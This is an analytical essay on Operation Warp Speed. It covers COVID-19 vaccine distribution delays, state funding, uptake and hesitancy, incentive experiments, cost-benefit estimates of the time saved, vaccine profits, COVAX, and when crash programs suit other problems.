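Federal planning worked well up to the delivery of doses to clinics. Warp Speed told states in November how many doses to expect. By 4 December, a week before authorization, states had to say where to send the first Pfizer doses. Shipping began the day after the FDA authorized the vaccine.

After delivery, 64 state, territorial and city health programs were mostly responsible for vaccinating people. Governors decided who could be vaccinated, according to HHS's *COVID-19 Vaccine Distribution*. When vaccinations fell short of expectations, Trump wrote on Twitter that the federal government had distributed the vaccines and that the states had to administer them.

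In September 2020, GAO had recommended that HHS set a date for publishing a national plan for vaccine distribution and vaccination, and explain how federal agencies would coordinate with nonfederal organizations. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed. It published initial planning documents that month, but by January 2021 it had not fully carried out the recommendation.

Federal control of the last step wasn't reliable either. In October, HHS arranged for CVS, Walgreens and a network of smaller pharmacies to vaccinate residents of nursing homes and other long-term care facilities. The pharmacies would store the vaccine, send staff to each home and report the results, sparing the homes and local health departments most of the work. By 30 December, only 170,000 people in these facilities had received a dose, although the program had distributed 2.2 million doses for them, according to SowetanLIVE's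 *U.S. vaccinations in 2020 falling far short of target of 20 mln* (2020).

A week later, the pharmacies had given about 15% of their doses, compared with about 35% for all other providers. The comparison is a little unfair to the pharmacies, because their staff had to visit thousands of buildings on scheduled days, while a hospital could vaccinate its own workers. State and local officials later told GAO that federal programs had helped people at higher risk get vaccinated. But the slow start in nursing homes shows that a lack of federal involvement was not the only problem.

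### Late money for the states

The federal government asked states to be ready to distribute a vaccine by 1 November 2020. A month before that date, states were only starting to receive their shares of the first $200 million for preparation, according to Roll Call's *States push for more funds and guidance on vaccine distribution* (2020). The $200 million was about 1% of the value of the contracts for the six vaccines. Talking Points Memo's *Billions Are Still Needed To Distribute A COVID Vaccine* reported that North Dakota's share came to around 50 cents per resident and California's to 70 cents.

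On 15 October, the associations of state health officials and immunization managers asked Congress for $8.4 billion. Their letter, ASTHO and AIM (2020), lists what the money was for:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Recruiting and training staff | $3 billion |
| Cold storage, transport and related training | $1.2 billion |
| State and local vaccination infrastructure | $1 billion |
| Additional vaccination sites | $1 billion |
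| Tracking coverage, safety and effectiveness | $700 million |
| Modernizing immunization records | $500 million |
| Outreach and efforts to build confidence | $500 million |
| Regulation and oversight of emergency authorizations | $500 million |

Senior officials lobbied Congress against giving states more money for the vaccine rollout, according to STAT reporting summarized in The Week's *Trump appointees aggressively lobbied against giving states COVID-19 vaccine rollout funds*. One of them, Paul Mango of HHS, accepted that states could use the money but questioned whether they needed it for vaccination when they hadn't spent what they already had, Talking Points Memo reported. A White House spokesman also said states wouldn't bear most of the costs. The federal government had bought the doses and would cover shipping and storage, and insurers would pay for the injections, according to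 Good Morning America.

These arguments don't account for when the costs arise. An insurer pays for an injection after a nurse has given it, but a health department has to hire the nurse, find a building and set up a booking system beforehand. The states' slow spending is also a reason to send money sooner. Claire Hannan, who led the immunization managers' association, said states couldn't wait months for funds and then "in 24 hours begin vaccinating", Becker's Hospital Review reported.

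The CDC announced another $140 million on 15 December, the day after the first vaccinations, according to Inside Health Policy's *Cities, Counties Ask CDC For $8 Billion To Distribute COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020). In late December, Congress gave the CDC $8.75 billion for vaccination, at least $4.5 billion of it for state, local, territorial and tribal health departments. The first $3 billion went out in January. California's share was $357 million, PBS reported, almost 13 times its share of the original $200 million.

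Spending the money in the summer of 2020 would have been a good bet, even though nobody knew yet whether a vaccine would work. Any of the six vaccines would have needed vaccinators and clinics, so the money would have been wasted only if all six failed. Suppose there was a two-in-three chance that at least one would work, as the economists' model implied, and that spending $8.4 billion early would have saved one month. By the break-even rule, the spending was worthwhile if that month's delay did more than $4.2 billion of harm. A slow start to vaccination caused only part of the pandemic's harm, but 3% of the economists' lowest estimate of the pandemic's monthly cost would have been enough.

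But money alone didn't end the delay. The share of shipped doses that clinics had given rose from 23% to 36% in the first two weeks of January, before states could have spent much of their new funding. According to Advisory Board (2021), officials blamed the holidays and snowstorms for part of the slow start. S&P Global reported that Nancy Messonnier, a senior CDC official, expected the pace to rise quickly as hospitals and health departments gained experience. Rehearsals in the autumn could have provided some of that experience, but states didn't yet have the money to hire the staff for them.

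### Why clinics couldn't plan

States learned each Tuesday how many doses they could order. Some officials and health care groups told GAO that states often didn't know how many doses would arrive or when, so local clinics couldn't tell how many appointments to offer. A clinic would have to turn people away if it offered too many and would have doses left over if it offered too few.

The confusion was greatest in mid-January, when HHS Secretary Alex Azar urged states to open vaccination to more people but the states did not get more vaccine. Azar had also announced that the government would stop holding back second doses, so governors expected larger shipments. Perna then told Oregon's governor, Kate Brown, that there was no federal reserve to release, and New York's weekly allocation fell from 300,000 doses to 250,000, according to Advisory Board (2021). Azar called the governors' criticism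 "completely misleading", KFF Health News reported.

Something similar had happened in the 2009 swine flu pandemic. HHS had led states to expect 120–160 million doses that October, but fewer than 17 million reached them by the end of the month. Health departments had to cancel clinics they had already advertised. GAO had studied that campaign and warned that promising too much would damage the government's credibility.

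Eligibility rules also slowed vaccination, though for a good reason. On 1 December, the CDC's advisers recommended starting with health workers and residents of long-term care facilities, about 24 million people. To vaccinate 20 million by New Year, clinics would have had to reach more than 80% of this group within 18 days. The advisers didn't settle the next groups until 20 December, when they chose people aged 75 or over and frontline workers such as police officers and teachers. States could change these priorities. Strict rules protect the people most in danger or most exposed to the virus, but they leave doses in freezers when the first group is slow to come forward. Loosening the rules gets doses used faster but risks letting healthy people with free time and a fast internet connection get them first.

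Pfizer's vaccine needed ultra-cold storage, which many doctors' offices didn't have. Its smallest order was 975 doses, compared with 100 for vaccines that went through the central distributor. In 2009, even orders of 100 had been too large for some providers, and states had spent a lot of staff time dividing them. A small rural clinic therefore had to get Pfizer doses from a larger site or wait for Moderna's vaccine.

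Software caused problems even where the government had paid for it early. In May 2020, the CDC hired the consulting firm Deloitte for nearly $16 million to build a system for managing vaccinations, and it awarded the firm another $28 million in December. Clinics found that the system canceled appointments at random and locked staff out. Many states abandoned it, and some officials tracked vaccinations by hand, according to American Oversight, a group that obtains government records.

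Faulty records could also reduce a county's supply, because vaccine was meant to go where clinics were using it. Halifax County in North Carolina had used every dose it received, but problems with the state's data system made it look as if the county had doses left. Some counties got fewer doses as a result, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *If vaccine administration is lagging, why are hospitals, cities and states running*.

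### How the pace rose

Clinics gave about 550,000 doses a day in the first half of January, then averaged 1.9 million a day until 27 March. The rate peaked in mid-April at more than 3 million a day.

Larger supplies made much of this possible. In the ten weeks to 27 March, the government shipped about 2.1 million doses a day, only slightly more than clinics gave. The stock of unused doses grew from 19.5 million to 32.8 million, but clinics were using doses faster, so it would last 17 days instead of 35. By then, production was again the main limit on vaccination.

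In late January, the new administration also began giving states three weeks' notice of their supply. It sent doses directly to retail pharmacies and community health centers, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency opened or supported mass vaccination sites, some with military staff. GAO's *COVID-19 Vaccine Distribution and Communication* found that states struggled to plan their own distribution around these programs because they had little or no information about where the federal doses were going.

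These changes came within a few weeks of practice, new money and better supply, so their effects are hard to separate. Together they largely ended the first delay within about three months of the first vaccination.

### When demand ran out

By early July 2021, vaccination had slowed to roughly half a million doses a day, even though every adult could get a free vaccine. President Biden's goal was for 70% of adults to have at least one dose by 4 July, and the country reached that level about a month late. The problem had become uptake, the share of people or organizations offered a measure who adopt it. Low uptake can also limit the benefit of a software fix.

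*Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered* (Hanney, Straus and Holmes, 2022) compares seven countries as of the end of 2021. The table's last column gives each country's rank among 195 countries in a 2019 index of epidemic readiness.

| Country | Share of population fully vaccinated | Readiness rank in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 77.2% | 5 |
| Australia | 76.2% | 4 |
| New Zealand | 75.2% | 35 |
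| Germany | 70.9% | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 70.5% | 2 |
| Brazil | 66.9% | 22 |
| United States | 63.0% | 1 |

The United States had the lowest share of the seven, even though it had more early supply than most of them and ranked first for readiness. By May 2023, when the public health emergency ended, its share had risen only to about 70%. Just 17% of Americans had taken the updated booster introduced the previous autumn.

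Vaccination rates varied widely by age, state and political party. At the end of 2021, almost nine in ten Americans aged 65 or over were fully vaccinated. More than three-quarters of Vermont's population was fully vaccinated, compared with fewer than half of people in Idaho and Alabama. The gap between parties was even larger. In a September 2021 survey by KFF, a health research organization, 90% of Democrats said they had received at least one dose, compared with 58% of Republicans. Black, Hispanic and white adults reported nearly equal rates, so the racial gap that many officials had feared had mostly closed by then.

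KFF and the Peterson Center on Healthcare estimated that vaccination could have prevented about 234,000 deaths among American adults between June 2021 and March 2022, when doses were freely available. D'Souza and colleagues cite an estimate that vaccines prevented 235,000 deaths in their first ten months, which is nearly the same number. The first estimate is uncertain because people who refused vaccination also differed from vaccinated people in health and behavior, but it would have to be many times too high for the loss of life to be minor.

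### Did the speed itself create doubt?

Some people distrusted the vaccines because they had arrived so quickly. In December 2020, KFF asked adults who didn't expect to get vaccinated for their main reasons. The most common were possible side effects (59%), a lack of trust in the government to make sure the vaccine was safe and effective (55%), the vaccine's newness (53%) and the role of politics in its development (51%).

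The program's name may have made this worse. Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease scientist, worried in 2020 that people who heard "warp speed" would think scientists were skipping safety steps. Companies had mostly risked money rather than safety, but people could not tell that from a name that mentioned only speed.

Polls by the Pew Research Center fit this explanation. The share of Americans who said they would probably or definitely get vaccinated fell from 72% in May 2020, the month the program began, to 51% in September. In the September poll, 78% worried more that approval would move too fast than too slowly. The share willing to get vaccinated fell by about 21 percentage points among both Republicans and Democrats.

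The name "Warp Speed" probably did some harm in 2020, but it's a poor explanation for the refusals that lasted. The polls can't show how much of the decline in willingness to be vaccinated came from the name. Trump's talk of a vaccine before the election gave people another reason to suspect that politics was driving the schedule. Willingness also recovered to 60% in November, after the first good trial results, and to 69% in February 2021, counting people who had already been vaccinated. The evidence seems to have reassured many people who had worried about the speed. By late 2021, Republicans were the group most likely to refuse, even though a Republican president had launched the program and praised its speed.

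### Reminders, payments, lotteries and mandates

Researchers tested several ways of raising uptake, and the results depended heavily on whom they were trying to persuade.

Reminders helped people who were already willing. In early 2021, Hengchen Dai and colleagues sent a text reminder with a booking link to randomly chosen patients of a Los Angeles health system the day after they became eligible. The reminder raised the share who got vaccinated by 3.6 percentage points, a relative increase of about a quarter. Some of these patients would presumably have been vaccinated later anyway, so the reminders may have sped up vaccination more than they increased it.

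Small payments can work too. Pol Campos-Mercade and colleagues offered a random group of Swedish adults under 50 about $24 to get vaccinated within 30 days. The offer raised the vaccination rate from 71.6% to 75.8%. Like the text messages, it reached people when vaccines had just become available to them.

The results were worse among people who had already turned the vaccine down. In mid-2021, Tom Chang, Mireille Jacobson and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 2,701 unvaccinated members of a California health plan for people on low incomes. They tested payments of $10 and $50, health messages and an easier way to book. None of these detectably increased vaccination. The trial was too small to rule out a modest effect, but it suggests that money and convenience are less likely to persuade people who oppose vaccination than people who are undecided.

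Vaccine lotteries got a lot of attention but had little measurable benefit. In May 2021, Ohio offered vaccinated adults a chance to win one of five $1 million prizes. One comparison with other states found no increase in vaccination, while another found that the lottery raised the vaccinated share of the population by a little under one percentage point. In Philadelphia, Katherine Milkman and colleagues tested a lottery by giving residents of randomly chosen zip codes 50 to 100 times the usual chance of winning. They found no overall benefit across the three drawings, and any increase in vaccinations was unlikely to have exceeded 9%.

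Mandates had the largest effects. Alexander Karaivanov and colleagues found that weekly first doses in Canadian provinces rose by more than 60% after governments announced that people would need proof of vaccination to enter places such as restaurants and gyms. They estimated that by the end of October 2021 such rules had raised the share of people aged 12 or over with at least one dose by up to 5 percentage points in Canada, 8 in France and 12 in Italy. Governments didn't introduce the rules at random, so other events may account for part of the increase, but the jump followed each announcement so closely that the timing is hard to explain otherwise.

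A government can announce a vaccine mandate for little money, but it needs legal authority and enough public support to enforce it. In January 2022, the US Supreme Court blocked a federal rule that would have required large employers to have their workers vaccinated or regularly tested, but it allowed a narrower rule for health workers.

### Too little money, or the wrong kind of problem?

One explanation for both delays is that the government paid generously for vaccines and neglected everything after delivery. This fits the first delay well, because states asked for money in time but got most of it after vaccination had begun. Hiring, training and preparing clinics could have gone ahead during the trials, as work on the factories did.

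A lack of funding explains the second delay, refusal, less well. In March 2021, Congress added another $7.5 billion for vaccine distribution and $1 billion for building confidence, twice what the states had requested for outreach, but refusal remained common. Defenders of the funding explanation can reply that the money came after opinions had divided along party lines, and that a campaign through local doctors and churches in the summer of 2020 might have done better, though nobody can test this now. But the failed payments in California and the weak results of lotteries give little reason to think that spending more in the same ways would have persuaded most of those who refused.

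Alternatively, vaccination may have lagged because delivery depends on local capacity and uptake depends on consent, and federal money can build these only slowly. The international comparison gives this explanation some support. Hanney and colleagues point out that the index that ranked the United States first for readiness ranked it 175th out of 195 for access to health care. Brazil vaccinated a larger share of its population than the United States did, even though Brazil's president publicly disparaged the vaccines, perhaps because the country had run a free national immunization program for decades. Comparing two countries can't settle the question, and Britain and Canada, both wealthy countries with universal health care, didn't do equally well.

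D'Souza and colleagues distinguish programs that create a new technology from programs that support the wide adoption of an existing one, and they compare the second kind to building railways and highways. Warp Speed's leaders had freedom over development and manufacturing, but not over county health departments, let alone individuals' decisions about vaccination.

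## How much time did the program save, and was it worth the cost?

Operation Warp Speed probably saved months, rather than the nine years the usual comparison implies. The FDA would probably have authorized Pfizer's vaccine at about the same time without the program. It did more to increase supply in the first half of 2021, especially by paying for Moderna's trials and factories. Those months were still worth much more than the program cost.

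D'Souza and colleagues write that the program cut the typical timeline from ten years to ten months. Slaoui said it had completed tasks in six months that normally take seven years, Michigan Public reported. Both compare the program with ordinary vaccine development outside a pandemic. But the pandemic would have happened without Warp Speed, and companies and governments around the world were already hurrying.

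Ten years is also only an average. *International Collaboration to Ensure Equitable Access to Vaccines for COVID-19* (Eccleston-Turner and Upton, 2021) reports that the fastest development of an entirely new vaccine before COVID-19 took four years. That was the mumps vaccine, about 50 years earlier, according to the Washington Examiner's *Operation Warp Speed's success*.

### What earlier science contributed

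The mRNA vaccines depended on four inventions, whose history Lalani, Nagar and colleagues (2023), in *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines*, traced along with the public money behind them:

- **Fat particles to carry the mRNA.** Researchers discovered the first such particles in the 1960s. Pieter Cullis and colleagues in Canada later developed versions that protect mRNA and help it enter cells.
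- **mRNA that the body tolerates.** mRNA made in a laboratory used to cause strong inflammation. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman found a way around this in 2005, after more than a decade of work.
- **A stabilized spike protein.** After a vaccine against another respiratory virus failed in 1966, researchers spent decades working out why. By 2013 they knew that the best target was the shape a viral protein has before it fuses with a cell. They found that shape for a human coronavirus in 2016, and for the COVID-19 virus within weeks in early 2020.
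- **Vaccines made from mRNA.** Scientists first tested one in mice in 1993. The first human trial, of a rabies vaccine, began in 2013 after the US Defense Department funded its developer, CureVac.

Lalani and colleagues found that the US government spent at least $337 million on directly related research and development between 1985 and 2019. Another 603 NIH grants, worth $5.9 billion, were less directly related. The two sums together are much smaller than Warp Speed's budget, but the work took decades because each discovery built on earlier ones, so spending the same money in the spring of 2020 could hardly have replaced it.

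The companies also had earlier experience. In 2016 BARDA awarded Moderna $148 million for an mRNA vaccine against Zika, which paid for trials and manufacturing capacity as well as research. *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems* (Okuyama, 2022) compares Moderna and BioNTech with a Japanese company that failed to develop an mRNA vaccine quickly, and concludes that Moderna and BioNTech were fast partly because of years of research and trials on other diseases. A comparison with one company is weak evidence, but Paul Mango, a program official, also called mRNA technology "critical to our success" in The Daily Signal's *How Operation Warp Speed Got Vaccines Out in Less Than a Year*.

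However, the world could have had some vaccine within about a year even without mRNA. The Chinese companies Sinovac and Sinopharm used killed virus, a long-established method, and both had emergency authorization in China by early 2021. Golob and colleagues report preliminary efficacy figures for Sinovac's vaccine ranging from 50% in Brazil to 91% in Turkey. The newer science therefore probably did more to make the vaccines effective than to make a vaccine possible.

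### What the epidemic contributed

The trials finished quickly largely because so many people were catching the virus, but also because they counted any case with symptoms that a laboratory test confirmed. Golob and colleagues explain that proving protection against severe disease or death would have required many more volunteers and might have delayed the result. Warp Speed could pay for large trials and coordinate their rules, but it couldn't make infections more common.

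### Would the vaccines have come anyway?

Pfizer is the best evidence that a vaccine would have arrived in 2020 without the program, because it finished first without the program's development money. The government's order guaranteed it a buyer, but other rich countries wanted the doses too. Ahuja and colleagues think that such orders gave companies more certainty without greatly increasing their incentive to invest.

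Pfizer's production was less impressive than its trial. The company originally expected to deliver 40 million doses in 2020 and managed half that. It argued that earlier investment in its supply chain could have helped it expand production faster, and it later needed the government's help to get materials. The program probably increased Pfizer's output in 2021, even if it didn't speed up the vaccine's authorization.

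Moderna is the best evidence that the program mattered. BARDA paid about $1.7 billion for its trials, far more than the company could easily have raised. Investors might have stepped in after the first good results, so nobody can say how long Moderna would have taken without public money. A delay of several months seems plausible, because the company would have had to raise the money before starting a 30,000-person trial or committing to large factories.

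Britain also moved as fast as the United States. Hanney and colleagues describe how Oxford University, building on years of research at its Jenner Institute, developed its vaccine as quickly as the mRNA vaccines were developed. Britain authorized the Oxford vaccine in late 2020 and had started using Pfizer's shortly before the United States did. It had ordered several vaccines before knowing whether they would work, so its experience supports that method but also shows that other governments could use it.

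Britain had a permanent network for running trials throughout its National Health Service, which it couldn't have bought in 2020. That spring, researchers set up a large trial of COVID-19 treatments there in nine days. Three months later, they had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among critically ill patients.

The European Union invested more cautiously, according to Ahuja and colleagues. Its regulators authorized Moderna's vaccine less than three weeks after the FDA, but doses arrived slowly, partly because AstraZeneca missed deliveries. Yet by the end of 2021, Germany had fully vaccinated a larger share of its people than the United States. Early spending seems to have brought doses sooner without giving the United States a lasting lead in the share of people vaccinated.

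### What the estimates of lives and money compare

In a frequently quoted estimate, *Estimated Number of COVID-19 Infections, Hospitalizations, and Deaths Prevented Among Vaccinated Persons* (Steele, Couture and colleagues, 2022) found that vaccination prevented 235,000 deaths and 1.6 million hospitalizations in its first ten months. This is the value of having vaccines at all, and much of it would have remained if the same vaccines had come a few months later. *Estimating COVID-19 Infections, Hospitalizations, and Deaths Following the US Vaccination Campaigns* is more useful for judging speed because it also considers a slower campaign. The table compares these results with two estimates in dollars.

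| Situations compared in the United States | Estimated difference | What the estimate values |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccination or none, December 2020 to September 2021 | 235,000 deaths and 1.6 million hospitalizations | Vaccines |
| Vaccination or none, December 2020 to June 2021 | 241,000 deaths and 1.1 million hospitalizations | Vaccines |
| Vaccination at the actual pace or half of it, December 2020 to June 2021 | 77,000 deaths and 336,000 hospitalizations | Speed |
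| The pandemic or no pandemic | $26 billion a day | Avoiding all harm |
| The same vaccine supply from 1 January or 1 April 2021 | $390 billion | Speed |

Steele and colleagues estimated the risk of infection, hospitalization and death for people who were not yet immune, by age, month and state. They then applied those risks to the larger number of people who would have lacked immunity without vaccines. They estimated that vaccines prevented 175,000 to 305,000 deaths. The true number may be higher, because they left out the protection that unvaccinated people get when vaccination reduces the spread of the virus.

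The first two estimates in the table agree less than they seem to, because the second covers three fewer months. Other estimates differ even more. Steele and colleagues calculated that vaccines had prevented about 27,000 deaths by 9 May 2021, while Gupta and colleagues, using another method, put the number at 139,000. For roughly the first six months, *The impact of COVID-19 vaccination in the US* (Yamana, Galanti and colleagues, 2023) found that vaccination prevented just over 8 million confirmed cases, while the study that modeled a slower campaign found that it prevented more than 14 million cases.

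The Institute for Progress credits Warp Speed with saving 140,000 lives and $1.8 trillion by May 2021. Gupta and colleagues estimate that vaccination as a whole saved almost the same number of lives, so the Institute's figure includes people whom Pfizer's vaccine would have saved without the program.

### Putting a price on three months

The figure of $26 billion a day, which D'Souza and colleagues cite, comes from a forecast that the pandemic would cost the United States $16 trillion in deaths, illness and lost output. A vaccine would pay for itself by arriving a day sooner only if the whole vaccination campaign also moved forward by a day and then ended the harm completely. Vaccination reduced the harm but didn't end it.

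*Vaccine Progress, Stock Prices, and the Value of Ending the Pandemic* (Acharya et al., 2024) instead measured how the stock market responded when the expected date of a vaccine changed during 2020. It estimated that ending the pandemic would have been worth 5–15% of total wealth but, again, no program achieved this.

Ahuja and colleagues came closer to valuing speed itself. They assumed that the United States could vaccinate 37.5 million people a month, reaching 70% of the population by July 2021 if it started on 1 January, or by October if it started on 1 April. They valued the three-month difference at $390 billion, or about $130 billion a month.

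That is about a sixth of the monthly harm implied by the $16 trillion forecast. Ahuja and colleagues assumed smaller economic losses and expected better treatments and other measures to halve the harm before a vaccine arrived. They later acknowledged that this expectation was too optimistic, because infections were at a record high that December.

They also put a much lower value on each death. They started with $7 million for a whole life, but assumed that a person who died of COVID-19 lost only ten years out of 71, or about $1 million per death. D'Souza and colleagues used the government's full $11.3 million per death. The 235,000 deaths that Steele and colleagues counted are worth about $230 billion by the first method and $2.7 trillion by the second. The choice matters because about two-thirds of those deaths were among people aged 65 or over.

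The three months are an assumption too. Ahuja and colleagues call a delay of only three months "very ambitious" for a company that waits for approval before building. Merck took seven months to convert its filling line, so early factories may have saved more time than assumed. But the calculation covers all early capacity for three vaccines, including capacity that Pfizer built at its own risk. A third of the total was for AstraZeneca's vaccine, which Americans never got. The $390 billion is therefore an estimate of what early factories were worth, whoever paid for them, rather than what Warp Speed added.

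### How much of the benefit belongs to the program?

The estimate for a half-speed campaign gives a rough idea of the program's own effect. Pfizer and Moderna each supplied a little under half of American doses through the end of March 2021. If Pfizer's vaccine had arrived on schedule but Moderna's had come much later, vaccination might have gone about half as fast, which would have meant about 77,000 more deaths by the end of June (range 48,000 to 105,000).

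The real effect could be smaller, since someone else might have funded Moderna, or larger, since Pfizer might have produced less without the government's help. But the lives saved would be worth about $76 billion at the lower value per death prevented and about $870 billion at the higher one. Both exceed the highest cost estimate, $31 billion, even without counting savings on hospital care or benefits to the economy.

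The program didn't have to save much time to be worth its cost. At $130 billion a month, moving the whole campaign forward by about a week would have covered $31 billion.

Much of the budget also went to doses that the country would have had to buy even without hurrying, so by the break-even rule that money isn't a cost of speed. Lalani and colleagues found that the government spent $31.9 billion on the two mRNA vaccines up to March 2022, including $29.2 billion on doses. Their total covers a longer period than Warp Speed and includes a billion doses for other countries.

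### Public risk and private profit

Critics accept that the vaccines were valuable but object to who profited from them. Eccleston-Turner and Upton write that at-risk funding "privatizes profit and socializes risk". The public loses its money if a vaccine fails, while the company keeps the profit if it succeeds. According to CEPR's *Massive Public Investment Made COVID-19 Vaccines Possible*, the government paid an average of $20.69 for an mRNA dose that cost an estimated $1–3 to manufacture. *REACTION*, a statement from the campaign group People's Vaccine Alliance, puts the industry's profit from COVID-19 vaccines at $75 billion.

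Moderna later planned to raise its price by nearly 400%. Ramachandran (2023) recounts in *If Left Unchecked* that a Senate committee called the company's chief executive to explain the increase.

Defenders can reply that manufacturing cost leaves out research, failed projects and new factories. D'Souza and colleagues also cite an estimate that each course of early vaccine capacity was worth $5,800 to the world, while the United States paid at most $40 per course. That made the vaccines a bargain for the public, but companies might still have made them for lower profits.

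The criticism is much stronger for Moderna than for Pfizer, which took more of the risk itself. NIH scientists had helped develop Moderna's vaccine and BARDA had paid for its trials, so the government could reasonably have asked for a limit on later prices. Harder bargaining might have delayed the contract, but Moderna needed the money and had less reason than Pfizer to walk away.

### COVAX and the countries that waited

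Poorer countries waited much longer for vaccines, although an international program called COVAX used the same methods as Warp Speed. The World Health Organization and two vaccine organizations, CEPI and Gavi, set it up in 2020 to develop vaccines and share them fairly. COVAX backed several candidates, paid for factories during the trials and promised to buy successful vaccines. For example, CEPI put about $383 million into AstraZeneca's manufacturing, and the company began production in June 2020, before it knew whether its vaccine worked.

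COVAX aimed to distribute 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. Eccleston-Turner and Upton report that it needed $6.4 billion for manufacturing and related preparation before the end of 2020 and failed to raise it. This sum was only slightly more than the value of the US contracts with Pfizer. Some of COVAX's supply deals were also weaker than the firm orders rich countries had signed. It had a "statement of intent" for 200 million doses from Sanofi and a "memorandum of understanding" for 500 million from Janssen. COVAX did not deliver its billionth dose until January 2022.

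Ahuja and colleagues' model helps explain why rich countries preferred to buy for themselves. In the model, the United States would gain $247 billion from its own program but only $114 billion from a global one that shared doses by population. The global program also looks worse for the world, at $490 billion compared with $725 billion. But the model assigns a life a value in proportion to a country's income per person, so saving someone in a poor country counts for less. Someone who values all lives equally has a much stronger case for sharing doses by population.

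American spending did eventually help other countries, through donations and factories that could supply them later. This only partly answers the critics, because doses that arrive after a wave of infections can't prevent its deaths. D'Souza and colleagues recommend agreeing before the next pandemic on rules and funding for sharing vaccines, while governments aren't yet competing for doses.

### Was the program too small?

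The economists who advised governments thought every government spent too little. Ahuja and colleagues had urged high-income countries to invest $100 billion or more in total, and met "sticker shock" everywhere. In their model, the recommended capacity would have let the United States finish vaccinating in March 2021 instead of July, a gain worth another $167 billion. The world would have finished in October 2021 instead of June 2022, a gain worth $1.1 trillion.

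The $167 billion estimate is probably too high. More money could not have immediately ended the shortages of materials and filling lines, and uptake was also a limit. In the model, vaccination is finished when 70% of people are vaccinated, but the United States had fully vaccinated only 63% by the end of 2021, long after supply had overtaken demand. The case for spending more is still good, because older people who wanted the vaccine were waiting for doses in January and February, and much of the benefit in the model comes from vaccinating people at high risk first.

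### Doubts about mRNA since 2025

Since 2025, American officials have been more concerned with mRNA technology than with Warp Speed's budget. In August 2025, HHS began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million, arguing that such vaccines don't protect well against respiratory infections like COVID-19 and flu.

Protection against infection weakened as the virus changed. Steele and colleagues assumed that the mRNA vaccines' effectiveness against infection in people aged 65 or over fell from 75% to 55% once the Delta variant arrived. They still estimated that vaccination prevented 58% of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred among adults in September 2021. Weaker protection against infection is a much better reason to improve the vaccines than to give up on the technology.

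*National Institutes of Health Funding for RNA Vaccine Research* (Chandrabhatla, Narahari et al., 2026) warns that the increased scrutiny could threaten decades of progress. Cutting this research saves little compared with the cost of an emergency program. It could also delay the next program, because money can't quickly produce the discoveries that program would need.

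## Which other problems suit this method?

The success of the vaccines led to calls for a "Warp Speed" against Alzheimer's disease, climate change and other problems. D'Souza and colleagues think that few problems need one. A crash program is expensive, and in slides presenting their paper, they add that it weakens the usual checks on waste and fraud. This may have happened when BARDA awarded Emergent its contract a month after finding serious faults at the Baltimore plant.

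### Five conditions

D'Souza and colleagues recommend a program like Warp Speed only for problems that meet five conditions:

- The problem is important enough for the national government to make it a top priority.
- It is urgent. Losses mount every week, and a solution may lose much of its value after a certain date.
- Solving it takes unusual coordination among government agencies and companies.
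- The program can aim for a well-defined technical goal.
- The commercial market wouldn't deliver a solution, or would deliver it too late.

The conditions exclude problems that a cheaper policy could handle. If a single agency can solve the problem, it can follow its normal procedures. If the problem isn't urgent, the government can back the most promising approach first and pay for others only if that one fails. And if customers will pay what a product is worth to society, companies already have a reason to develop it. Customers won't pay that much for vaccines, because the people they would otherwise have infected also benefit but don't pay.

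The Cancer Moonshot, a federal research initiative, resembled the Apollo program only in name, with a budget of $1.8 billion over seven years. Critics complain that it found no notable cure, but D'Souza and colleagues defend its modest size. Cancer kills about 600,000 Americans a year, close to the yearly toll of COVID-19 during the pandemic. But cancer doesn't close schools and businesses, a cure would earn its developer a fortune, and researchers may still need many basic discoveries that build on one another.

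Urgency is the hardest condition to apply. Under the break-even rule, early spending is worthwhile when a month of delay does enough harm, and a disease that has killed steadily for decades can do as much harm in a month as a new one. But a sudden emergency has a political advantage, because regulators and company managers are more willing to make exceptions to their usual rules when they expect the exceptions to end soon.

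### How mature must the technology be?

A target product profile is a written statement of what a finished product must do to be accepted. Warp Speed worked with the FDA and companies on such profiles for COVID-19 vaccines, so developers knew, for example, that the FDA wanted at least 50% efficacy. A profile also makes pull funding possible, since a government can't promise to pay for success without defining it. D'Souza and colleagues warn that a program without a clear target can lose direction and fail.

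It is hard to write a profile while the basic science is unsettled. D'Souza and colleagues therefore look at a technology's readiness level, on a scale from 1 (basic research) to 9 (in actual use). They put mRNA vaccines at about 6 or 7 just before the pandemic, roughly the stage of early trials in people. They think crash programs work best for technologies in the middle of the scale. Progress near the bottom depends on discoveries that nobody can schedule, while a technology near the top is almost finished and mainly needs people to start using it.

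Their main historical evidence comes from the Second World War. A wartime commission developed the first licensed influenza vaccine in the United States in less than two years. Scientists had been studying the virus since the 1930s, so the commission could combine existing knowledge of how to isolate, grow and purify it. The commission then worked out how to test the vaccine and make it on a large scale. Crash programs against anthrax and other unusual germs of military interest failed because scientists understood those germs far less.

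Comparing influenza and anthrax vaccines supports the argument but doesn't isolate the effect of scientific maturity. Influenza infects many people every winter, so researchers can count cases among vaccinated and unvaccinated volunteers. Anthrax is rare in people, so a vaccine against it would have been hard to test even if the science had been as advanced.

The Institute for Progress similarly advised governments in 2023 to use the method only when they can ask companies for something specific that doesn't depend on a major scientific breakthrough. Smartphones would have been a poor subject, because nobody knew in advance what customers would want. The institute suggested a universal flu vaccine as a possible next project. That seems doubtful by its own standard, since researchers have been looking for one for decades.

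### Tests and treatments for COVID-19

Operation Warp Speed also supported diagnostic tests and treatments, with many of the methods it used for vaccines. Each effort had one leader for science and one for operations, backed several candidates, and paid for manufacturing before knowing whether the products would succeed. But both had smaller budgets, looser management and less clearly defined portfolios than the vaccine effort.

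D'Souza and colleagues call the results mixed. The United States introduced testing more slowly than South Korea, but an NIH program later helped 32 products get emergency authorization and brought more than 840 million tests to market. For treatments, NIH organized nine shared trial plans between April 2020 and May 2021. These let researchers compare several drugs with a single control group, which takes fewer volunteers and less time.

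By November 2020, the FDA had authorized four treatments but had already withdrawn its authorization for one, hydroxychloroquine. The program's main hope was monoclonal antibodies, laboratory-made copies of a single antibody. Companies began making them in large quantities before the trials ended, but the antibodies soon became less effective as the virus evolved.

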